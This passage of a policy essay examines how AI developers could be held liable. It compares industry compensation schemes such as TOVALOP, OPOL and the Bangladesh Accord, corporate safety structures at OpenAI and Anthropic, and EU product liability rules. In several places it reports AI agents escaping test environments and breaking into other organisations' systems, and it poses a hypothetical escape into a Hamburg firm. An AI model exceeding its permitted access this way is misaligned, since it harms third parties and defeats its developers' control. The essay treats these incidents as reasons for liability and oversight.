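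Companies have copied the Accord in a few other places. In 2019 three fashion brands, a factory operator, unions and women's groups signed agreements against sexual violence in Lesotho's garment factories, enforceable by arbitration in the United States. Essex Court Chambers' *International arbitration agreements as a mechanism for climate change enforcements* (2022) also describes a similar agreement between H&M, an Indian supplier and labour organisations. Both examples are from the clothing industry. Graham Dunning, one of the arbitrators in the Accord cases, asked in a lecture published by Essex Court Chambers (2018) whether the model could work for environmental regulation, and attributed the Accord to a "coalescence of factors".

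### Oil tankers

Tanker owners and oil companies set up their own compensation scheme more than forty years before Rana Plaza. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled over 100,000 tonnes of crude oil, which polluted British and French coasts. Its owner was an offshore company with few assets that a British court could reach. Britain had a sister ship arrested in Singapore, and in 1969 Britain and France settled for a total of £3 million.

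Two voluntary agreements followed, and *Oil Spill Compensation*, a guide to the later treaties, calls the spill a major stimulus to both. *Pollution at Sea* adds another motive, with a first-hand account of two oil executives discussing how a voluntary scheme might persuade countries such as South Africa not to pass their own laws. Those talks had begun before the *Torrey Canyon* sank. The disaster probably made an existing plan urgent, as Rana Plaza did for the unions' memorandum, though the oil companies had written this plan themselves.

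The Tanker Owners' Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution, or TOVALOP, took effect in October 1969. Joining was optional, but the agreement bound owners who joined. A member had to clean up after a spill or reimburse the government that did, unless it proved that the spill was not its fault. This reversed the usual burden of proof in negligence.

The original limit was $100 per gross ton, up to $10 million. A tanker the size of the *Torrey Canyon* (about 61,000 gross tons) would have been covered for about $6.1 million, slightly less than Britain and France received. Members had to show that they could pay up to the limit, and most did so through P&I clubs, associations in which shipowners insure each other. On Christmas Eve 1968, according to ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years*, shipowners and insurers created a separate organisation to administer the agreement.

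In 1971 the oil companies added a second layer of compensation, CRISTAL. Under Cristal Limited's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution*, they paid into a fund for victims who could not get adequate compensation elsewhere. At first this raised the total available to $30 million per spill. CRISTAL applied only if a member owned the cargo and the tanker was covered by TOVALOP, so oil companies had good reason to hire tankers whose owners had signed TOVALOP. By 1977 TOVALOP covered 98 per cent of the tanker fleet outside the communist countries, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL* (1977).

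The scheme did not stop governments from legislating. States adopted a treaty on tanker owners' liability in November 1969, a month after TOVALOP began, and by 1977 the treaty had replaced TOVALOP in 32 countries. According to Marchand (2017), the private agreements served victims who had no adequate legal remedy while the treaties were being negotiated. Bessemer Clark's *The Future of TOVALOP* explains that the companies revised both agreements in 1978 to resemble the treaties. The companies let both lapse in February 1997. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World Hole appears in tanker spill cover*, they thought the agreements were no longer necessary or worth the cost, though an insurer warned that nobody knew what would happen after a spill in a country that had not joined the treaties.

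The current treaty makes the owner strictly liable, which means that the victim does not have to prove fault. IOPC Funds (2025), the intergovernmental bodies that pay compensation above the owner's limit, list the exceptions. The owner escapes liability only by proving that the damage

- resulted from war or a grave natural disaster,
- was wholly caused by a third party's sabotage, or
- was wholly caused by public authorities' negligence in maintaining lights or other navigational aids.

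The sabotage exception is reasonable for tankers, because few people sabotage them. In AI, the same exception could remove most of the liability that the rule is meant to impose. If someone used a model to attack a hospital, the developer would argue that a third party's deliberate act wholly caused the damage. An AI version would have to make developers liable for at least the kinds of misuse that their safeguards should prevent.

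Private contracts still supplement the treaty. Its liability limits are low for small tankers, so the international fund pays a large share of the cost of their spills. The owners of most small tankers have therefore signed another binding agreement, STOPIA, to pay up to 20 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR, a unit based on several major currencies) per spill. Skuld, one of the P&I clubs, notes that this equals the treaty limit for a ship of 29,548 tons. The clubs insure the ships, which makes it easy to reach nearly every owner.

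### Offshore oil rigs

The Offshore Pollution Liability Association's *Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement* (1974), known as OPOL, is a contract among offshore oil companies. They adopted it in September 1974, and it took effect the following May. It was meant to be temporary, until there was a treaty on offshore spills. States agreed on such a treaty in 1977, but it never took effect, so OPOL is still in force half a century later.

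OPOL members accept strict liability for pollution from their wells and platforms. Scott gives the cover as at least $250 million per incident. Each operator has to prove that it can pay, through insurance, a good credit rating, a guarantee from another company or its own financial strength. OPOL has no standing fund, and if an operator still fails to pay, the other members must cover the claim. Members therefore have a strong interest in checking each other's finances, and the Offshore Pollution Liability Association's *OPOL Rules* (2017) provide for evidence of financial responsibility on joining and afterwards.

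Two features help explain why OPOL has lasted. The British government makes membership a condition of an operating licence, so a company cannot leave and keep drilling in British waters. Members can also amend the contract with 75 per cent of the votes cast, which has let them raise the liability limit without replacing the contract. They could vote to lower the limit too, and coastal towns would have no say, but regulators who rely on OPOL would surely object.

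The limit is still small compared with the worst case. The Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, outside OPOL's area, cost BP more than $65 billion. OPOL's $250 million would have covered less than 0.5% of that.

### Genetically modified crops

In 2010 six companies (BASF, Bayer CropScience, Dow AgroSciences, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta) brought into force *The Compact* (2010), a contract covering damage to biological diversity from living modified organisms, which are mainly genetically modified crops. If a modified crop crossed with a wild plant and drove it out of its habitat, the country concerned could claim against the company that made the crop.

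According to CropLife International's *A Compact (Contractual Compensation Mechanism) Concerning Recourse in the Event of Damage*, the companies acted partly because critics kept asking why they did not stand behind their products if the products were so safe. The companies also faced the prospect of a treaty. States had been discussing international liability rules for almost ten years, and adopted them in October 2010, a month after Technology Networks' *Plant Science Industry Establishes The Compact* (2010) reported that the private scheme was in force. According to ASIL, the final treaty largely left countries to deal with damage through their own liability laws. EcoNexus' *Biotech Companies COMPACTing their responsibilties* accused the companies of using the Compact to lobby against stricter rules, while the companies said they only wanted to give countries another option.

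Only states can bring claims, and they must do so through binding arbitration. The agreement solves the privity problem from the first section because the companies have agreed among themselves to answer claims from states that never signed it. But a state has to prove that the damage is real and that a particular company's product caused it. A country that never surveyed its wild plants before the crop arrived would struggle to prove either. CropLife International describes the arrangement as similar to self-insurance, with no money set aside in a common fund.

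The definition of damage is also narrow. EcoNexus points out that it excludes harm to health and property, so a farmer gets no compensation if a neighbour's modified crop contaminates their organic maize. No claim under the Compact has become public. This could be because the crops did no serious ecological harm or because the conditions for a claim were too hard to meet, so it is weak evidence of whether the contract works. The promise certainly cost the companies little, and they believed their own risk assessments.

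### Would frontier developers sign?

The table compares the pressures that made other industries sign with those on frontier developers in December 2026.

| Pressure | Where it worked | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | The Accord, TOVALOP | Several break-ins by AI agents, but no comparable disaster |
| Threat of new laws | TOVALOP, the Compact | Weak in Washington, and the EU has already legislated |
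| Condition of a licence | OPOL | No government requires membership of a compensation scheme |
| Insurers | TOVALOP, STOPIA | No equivalent of the P&I clubs |
| Large customers | The Accord, CRISTAL | The Pentagon wanted fewer limits, not more |
| Organised claimants | The Accord | No body speaks for the likely victims |

The break-in at Hugging Face in July pushed developers to act, but the White House accord they signed in September has no penalties. The break-in looks more like the Tazreen fire than the Rana Plaza collapse, which led to a binding agreement. It would be foolish to wait for a worse accident, but the unions' experience suggests that someone should have a binding text ready beforehand. The unions had spent a year on theirs, and it took less than three weeks to turn it into the Bangladesh Accord.

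Oil and seed companies offered to pay for damage partly because they expected governments to impose something harsher. Fear of legislation can motivate companies before anyone is harmed, but American AI developers have little federal legislation to fear. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". State lawsuits such as California's may put more pressure on developers. A developer facing 50 attorneys general, each with a different theory of liability, could well prefer one compensation scheme with known limits, as the oil companies preferred one scheme to a patchwork of national laws.

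Cost is a further obstacle. A brand could meet its Accord duties for a tiny share of its revenue, and tanker owners passed the cost of insurance on to their customers. An AI developer that delays a model may lose $200 million, as in the first section's example, or its lead over competitors. I therefore expect developers to accept a duty to pay for harm long before they accept a duty to hold back a product.

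Such a contract could borrow most of its terms from OPOL. Suppose six developers accepted strict liability, up to $250 million per incident, for damage by AI agents that escape their control. Hugging Face could have claimed its losses from OpenAI without proving that a better test would have prevented the attack. If one member went bankrupt with a full claim outstanding, the other five would owe $50 million each (assuming equal shares), so each would want to know how carefully the others contain their agents. The contract would not forbid anyone to release a model, and $250 million would be far too little to cover a catastrophe. But developers could sign it without first agreeing on how dangerous their models are.

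Insurance for AI agents is difficult to find. P&I clubs can price the risk of tanker accidents because they have a century of records, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a solution from the nuclear industry. The law would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit and require them to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and press for better safety because they would have to pay for accidents. Trout's proposal is for legislation, but developers could adopt much of it by contract, as tanker owners did.

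The Accord offers another approach, because its contract bound the buyers and not the dangerous factories. Hospitals, banks and cloud companies could promise a union or charity that they would use models only from developers that admit independent inspectors and fix the faults the inspectors find. A developer that signed nothing might still have to comply to keep its customers. The buyers would need antitrust advice before agreeing to refuse a supplier together, and they have less power than the clothing brands had. A brand could choose among thousands of sewing factories, but a bank that wants the best model has perhaps three suppliers, and a competitor will buy whatever it turns down.

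## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety missions written into company law

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a public mission into company law and given a special body power over the board. Unlike a joint pause, such a mission does not require rivals to sign too. It also applies abroad because, under the internal affairs rule, the law of the place of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders wherever the company does business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company as incorporated in Delaware, with its head office in San Francisco. If Anthropic's directors broke its charter by approving a release in Tokyo, a court would normally judge them under Delaware law.

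American courts follow the rule so that directors do not owe contradictory duties in different places. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), an investor in a Delaware company relied on a California statute that would have let it block a merger. The Delaware Supreme Court held that only Delaware law applied, even if the company did most of its business in California. Some European countries used to apply the law of the place where a company had its real headquarters. EU court rulings since 1999 have largely ended this practice for companies from other member states, and Germany recognises American companies under a 1954 treaty.

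The rule does not help outsiders such as the hospital in the first section's example, because directors owe these duties to their company. A company can also change the law that governs it by reincorporating elsewhere. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that Atlas Energy Solutions, a Delaware company, proposed a move to Texas in October, citing its exposure to litigation. A developer could do the same if its board and shareholders agreed, so a great deal depends on who controls the board and the shareholder vote.

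### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company, OpenAI Group, are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in the certificate of incorporation. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's certificate commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

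Directors have a lot of freedom in striking this balance. They satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment would approve it. A board could delay a model for a year to test it, or release it next week on the theory that the revenue would pay for safety research, and would probably win in court either way. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities. The PBC form protects directors who give up business for that purpose, but does not require them to.

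Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, they must own, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, if that is less than 2 per cent.

Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 therefore made its mission much easier to enforce. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) valued the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. At that price, a 2 per cent stake would have cost $22 billion, whereas $2 million would have bought about 24,100 shares. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in May, which made a 2 per cent stake worth about $17 billion, so only its largest investors could sue while it remained private.

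An investor who thought Anthropic had sacrificed too much profit for safety could also use the same section to argue that the board had neglected shareholders' financial interests. The directors' wide discretion would protect them against that claim too.

A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must usually have owned shares when the board made the decision, and must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, but no published decision appears to have held directors liable for striking the wrong balance. Customers of Vital Farms, an egg producer and PBC, relied on consumer law when they sued in 2021 over its claims about the treatment of hens. Delaware also lets companies shield directors from personal liability for most failures of this kind, so directors rarely have to fear paying damages, and an injunction is the more realistic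 remedy.

A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote for this, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company's certificate requires more. Elon Musk's xAI was a benefit corporation under Nevada law but had given up that status by May 2024. This was not widely known until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

### How OpenAI's non-profit kept control

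OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to make money for investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, pressed the board to reinstate him. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

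The board clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without staff or computing power. It is unclear whether the directors were acting for safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its non-profit would give up control. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. State attorneys general supervise charities because a charity has no owners who could sue if its directors misuse its money. Delaware had authority because OpenAI's non-profit is incorporated there, and California because it operates there. Both could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, which gave them far more bargaining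 power than a customer or donor.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of OpenAI Group. It also received the sole right to appoint the group's directors and can remove them. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

### The undertakings to the attorneys general

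OpenAI obtained a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and signed a memorandum of understanding with California's, Rob Bonta. The terms that Jennings announced include several on safety:

- On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation and oversees how OpenAI and the affiliates it controls develop and deploy models.
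- The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own safety thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend all of the company's board meetings.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission is stricter than the ordinary PBC duty. Suppose OpenAI could earn $200 million by releasing a model two months early, but the model might help an amateur make a pathogen. An ordinary PBC's directors would weigh the money against the danger, while OpenAI Group's directors must ignore the money when they decide the safety question. They could still argue that the mission needs the revenue.

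The committee can stop a release without going to court, proving a loss or waiting for harm, which makes its power stronger than any contractual remedy described so far. Its weakness is that, when OpenAI restructured, three of its four members also sat on the company's board. The fourth was the chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He was the only one of the foundation's eight directors who was not on the company's board, so nearly all the directors supervising the company also ran it. The terms require the foundation to have at least two directors outside the company's board within a year, and Kolter counts as one of them.

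Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model, but he would not say whether it had ever done so. If its orders stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee always approves or privately gets OpenAI to make improvements.

Advance notice gives Jennings time to object or sue, but no veto. Enforcement depends on the two attorneys general. Bonta can rely on the signed memorandum, and both can use their general powers over charities. The terms give employees, users and people whom a model might harm no right to sue. Attorneys general are also elected politicians with many other cases, and their successors may care less about AI.

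Bonta is willing to take OpenAI to court, but California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on nuisance and consumer law, so the 2025 undertakings remain largely untested.

### Musk's lawsuit over the non-profit mission

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit and had enriched themselves. Three claims reached trial: breach of a charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and, against Microsoft, aiding the breach.

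A charitable trust exists when someone holds property that they may use only for a charitable purpose. A donor who gives money for a charity's general work usually cannot sue over how the charity spends it, though a donor who attaches specific conditions may be able to. Musk therefore had to show that his gifts came with an enforceable condition, such as a duty to remain a non-profit. OpenAI replied that the gifts came with no such commitment, and that Musk himself had at times pushed for a for-profit arm.

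In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued, because the evidence on whether his gifts had created a binding obligation was too evenly balanced. In January 2026 she sent the case to trial, including the question of whether a trust existed. She rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk lacked standing because his donations had passed through intermediaries, reasoning that it would leave many charitable trusts without anyone to enforce them.

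The trial did not resolve it, because on 18 May 2026 nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed, but she adopted its finding the same day. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) quotes her as seeing "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists the cut-off dates for these claims as August 2021 and August 2022, and November 2021 for the remaining claim. These dates are counted back from August 2024, when Musk filed his federal lawsuit, and November 2024, when he added Microsoft to it. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023,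 but the jury found that he had known of the conduct in question as early as 2021.

Because of the time limit, the court never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, whether Microsoft had helped, or whether a judge could undo the restructuring. Musk had asked the court to undo it, remove Altman and Brockman, and order a payment that CNN put at more than $130 billion and CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put at $150 billion. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had created great value for the non-profit. Their evidence was relevant to whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, but the verdict was not an endorsement of it.

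Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) expected the appeal to challenge both the finding on timing and the dismissal. That will be difficult, because appeals courts overturn a judge's findings of fact only for clear error. An argument that she applied the wrong legal test for when the clock starts might do better. (xAI has also appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but in a separate case about trade secrets.)

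The time limit makes it hard to enforce a mission. Companies often drift from their purpose in small steps, so a donor who sues early may have little evidence, and the deadline may pass before there is clear proof. California's attorney general has more time, because state law allows ten years for a claim to enforce a charitable trust. Bonta declined to join Musk's case in 2025 and instead negotiated his own terms with OpenAI.

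Musk's motives also made him poorly suited to represent the public. OpenAI's lawyer called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A rival can have a valid legal claim even if it sues out of self-interest, but it can also settle on terms that suit only itself.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, chose a different structure. In 2023 they gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect some of the company's directors. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic, which describes it as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

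The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. The shares pay no dividends and generally carry no vote on other matters. The number of directors the trust may elect grew over time and is now four of the board's seven.

If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model without adequate testing, they could not forbid the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 expressly denies the trust authority over daily management and strategy. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected to vote for a delay, or replace them with people who would. Those directors could also dismiss the chief executive, but they would owe the same duties to Anthropic and its shareholders as the rest of the board.

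The trust's power over the board depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that only three of the trust's four seats were filled in early October, because the trust had not replaced Jay Kreps after he resigned in May. The board was therefore evenly split between directors the trust had elected and other directors. The chief executive normally had the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust could not count on a majority for about five months.

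The trustees also need to know what the company is doing. The company must tell them in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A right to notice before every major release would be more useful, since releases happen more often and can do damage within days.

### How the trust can lose its power

Under the Anthropic charter in force before the listing, shareholders could not remove the trust's powers on their own. Converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other shareholders. Directors loyal to the trust could also block a charter amendment, since the board has to propose it.

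However, the trust has a separate agreement. When Anthropic announced the trust, it described it as an experiment and said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Critics worried that Amazon and Google, which had invested heavily in Anthropic, might help overrule the trust. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that neither company held voting shares, so neither would count towards such a majority.

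Another weakness is that if the trustees failed to protect the public from Anthropic, only Anthropic and some of its shareholders would have a clear right to sue them. The trust is a purpose trust, so it serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries who could go to court if the trustees neglected that aim. Its agreement instead allows the trust to be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

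In October loops also criticised the secrecy of the trust agreement and of a voting agreement that the trust appeared to be party to. The voting agreement might limit whom the trust could appoint as directors. loops suggested that the stock-market filing might lead Anthropic to publish both agreements, but argued that the public should not have to wait for the filing.

### What the S-1 added

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts five classes of stock, only one of which the company offered to the public.

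| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | No general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of board seats |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only |

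The single Class F share is the most important change. The Legal 500 compared the filing's seven drafts and found that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. A later draft added Class F. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the share. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of Class A shareholders.

The founders' voting power greatly exceeds their financial stake. Their holdings, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. At $83 each, these are worth about $141 billion, roughly an eighth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, so they have less personal reason to seek profit than most owners. But the charities that will receive the money also gain from a higher share price.

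The founders can settle most shareholder votes and normally decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not, but they cannot use their votes to elect the trust's four directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic knows of no direct precedent for this arrangement among public companies. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders.

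### Is the trust independent?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. They may therefore care more about the mission than the average investor does, but they also work for the founders. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave to bring Altman back. In a similar dispute, Anthropic's employees would have votes as well as the threat of leaving.

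According to thezvi, the trust will run Anthropic only after enough founders have left. The Class F share has no fixed expiry date, so the founders may still be in charge when powerful AI arrives. If they share the trust's view of safety, their control is useful protection against investors. But the trust matters most when the founders disagree with it about safety, which is also when they would want to overrule it.

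Another criticism is that the trust is a good governance body, not an AI safety body. One of its first trustees, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, left in 2024 for a government post. Anthropic has defended the later appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, by pointing to his background in law, governance and international affairs. Such experience is useful for choosing directors, but a trustee judging whether a model is safe would need technical advice from outside the company.

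Anthropic generally answers doubts about its independence by saying that the trustees have no financial interest in its success. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei went further on the day of the listing, promising to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required and saying that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Securities law may make it risky for Anthropic to mislead investors about such plans, but the statement gives the trust no new power.

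The trust has no public record of opposing the company. It did not publicly object in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its rule on pausing development, though it may have raised concerns in private or agreed that the rule was unwise. Anthropic has accepted large commercial losses for its principles, most clearly when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but management made that decision. The refusal shows what the founders were willing to do in 2026, but reveals little about whether the trust could make a less willing management do the same.

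### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the board | The foundation appoints every director | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders normally decide the rest |
| Who can stop a release | The foundation's safety committee, directly | The board, whose majority the trust can replace |
| Who can overrule the special body | A court, if an attorney general sues successfully | Founders together with employees, on thezvi's reading |
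| Who can enforce the rules from outside | Two attorneys general, and shareholders with at least 2 per cent | Shareholders with $2 million of stock |
| Known use against commercial interest | Altman's dismissal in 2023, reversed after five days | None by the trust |

OpenAI has the better legal rules. Its safety committee can act before a release, its directors must ignore profit on safety questions, and two public officials can go to court. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the people they supervise, but have weaker powers. A developer that wanted a stronger arrangement could combine the two. It could give the power to halt a release to a committee whose members have no other role in the company, and require the company to notify the committee of every planned launch. The charter could also prevent anyone from reducing the committee's powers without a public official's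 consent.

OpenAI's safety committee oversees only OpenAI and the affiliates it controls. Microsoft is not one of them, although it holds a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. Neither the committee nor Anthropic's trust has authority over Google, xAI or a developer in Hangzhou. If Anthropic held back a model and a rival released a similar one, Anthropic's directors would have kept to their mission, but the public would face much the same danger.

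The rules also depend on a small number of people being willing to use them. At OpenAI, a committee of four can halt a release, and if it fails to act, only two attorneys general or a very large investor have a realistic chance of forcing action. At Anthropic, thousands of shareholders can now sue under section 367, but most of them bought the shares to make money, and any who sued would have to persuade a judge that no sensible board could have approved the release.

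## Suing a foreign developer for harm: the EU Product Liability Directive and national tort law

People injured by an AI model can sue its developer in tort even if they have no contract with the developer and no rights under its charter. Such claims will become easier in the European Union from 9 December 2026, when new rules on defective products extend to AI.

### AI as a defective product

Since 1985, European law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods even if they took all reasonable care. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as goods. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) now counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the developer's servers, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

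Information is not a product under the Directive, so the publisher of a misleading e-book is not liable under it for the book's content. A developer may argue that a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is also information. The injured person would answer that the defect lies in the system that produced the advice, and courts will have to decide who is right.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its cybersecurity and any ability it has to keep learning. The Directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product to be capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

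This would suit AI claims very well, but the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time. Developers often find abilities in their models that they did not predict, so they will probably use this defence often. Member states can abolish it for particular kinds of product.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage. If someone got past a model's defective safeguards and used it to injure people, the developer could not reduce the compensation it owed by blaming the attacker. The claimant would still have to show that the safeguards fell below what the public could expect. This rule is better for claimants than the one in the tanker treaties, which excuse the owner if a saboteur wholly caused the spill.

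The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim, for

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm,
- damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and
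- the loss of data they do not use for work.

Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the Directive. If a defective model shut down the hospital in the first section's example, the hospital could not recover the cost of repairing its computers, but a patient injured as a result could claim. So could an insurer that had paid the patient and taken over the patient's rights.

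The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which would be very hard without the developer's records. So once the claimant has presented a plausible case, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

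A further presumption could matter more for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the model works to establish that difficulty. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

### Reaching a developer outside the EU

A developer in California or Hangzhou is liable in the same way as one in Paris, but suing it may be expensive. To give the injured person someone closer to sue, the Directive also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable. If there is neither, a company that stores, packs, addresses or dispatches the product can be liable if it does at least two of these. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot identify a responsible company within a month. For a model sold online, the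 importer would often be the developer's own European subsidiary. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who may now face claims under the Directive.

No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, so a waiver in a chatbot's terms of use has no effect on it. National law cannot cap it either.

### The start date and the gaps in national law

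The new rules cover products that manufacturers place on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones. But a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes from a software update or the model's continued learning. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on sale.

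Many countries have been slow to write the Directive into their own law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found in June that only Hungary had adopted a law and ten other states had published drafts, some of which differed from the Directive's text in small but possibly important ways. Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

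The delay matters because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and people who suffer losses because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

Britain is considering a similar change. In October its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, but its final report is not due until late 2027 (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026).

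The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Under its main provision, as described in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence and, if the provider refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a wider retreat from regulation, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Companies, and anyone with a purely financial loss, must therefore rely on national law without the proposed rules on disclosure and presumed breach.

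### When a model under test enters a foreign company's systems

Suppose a developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model. The model escapes the test environment, enters the systems of a logistics company in Hamburg and corrupts its records. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was similar, and Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their own systems, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

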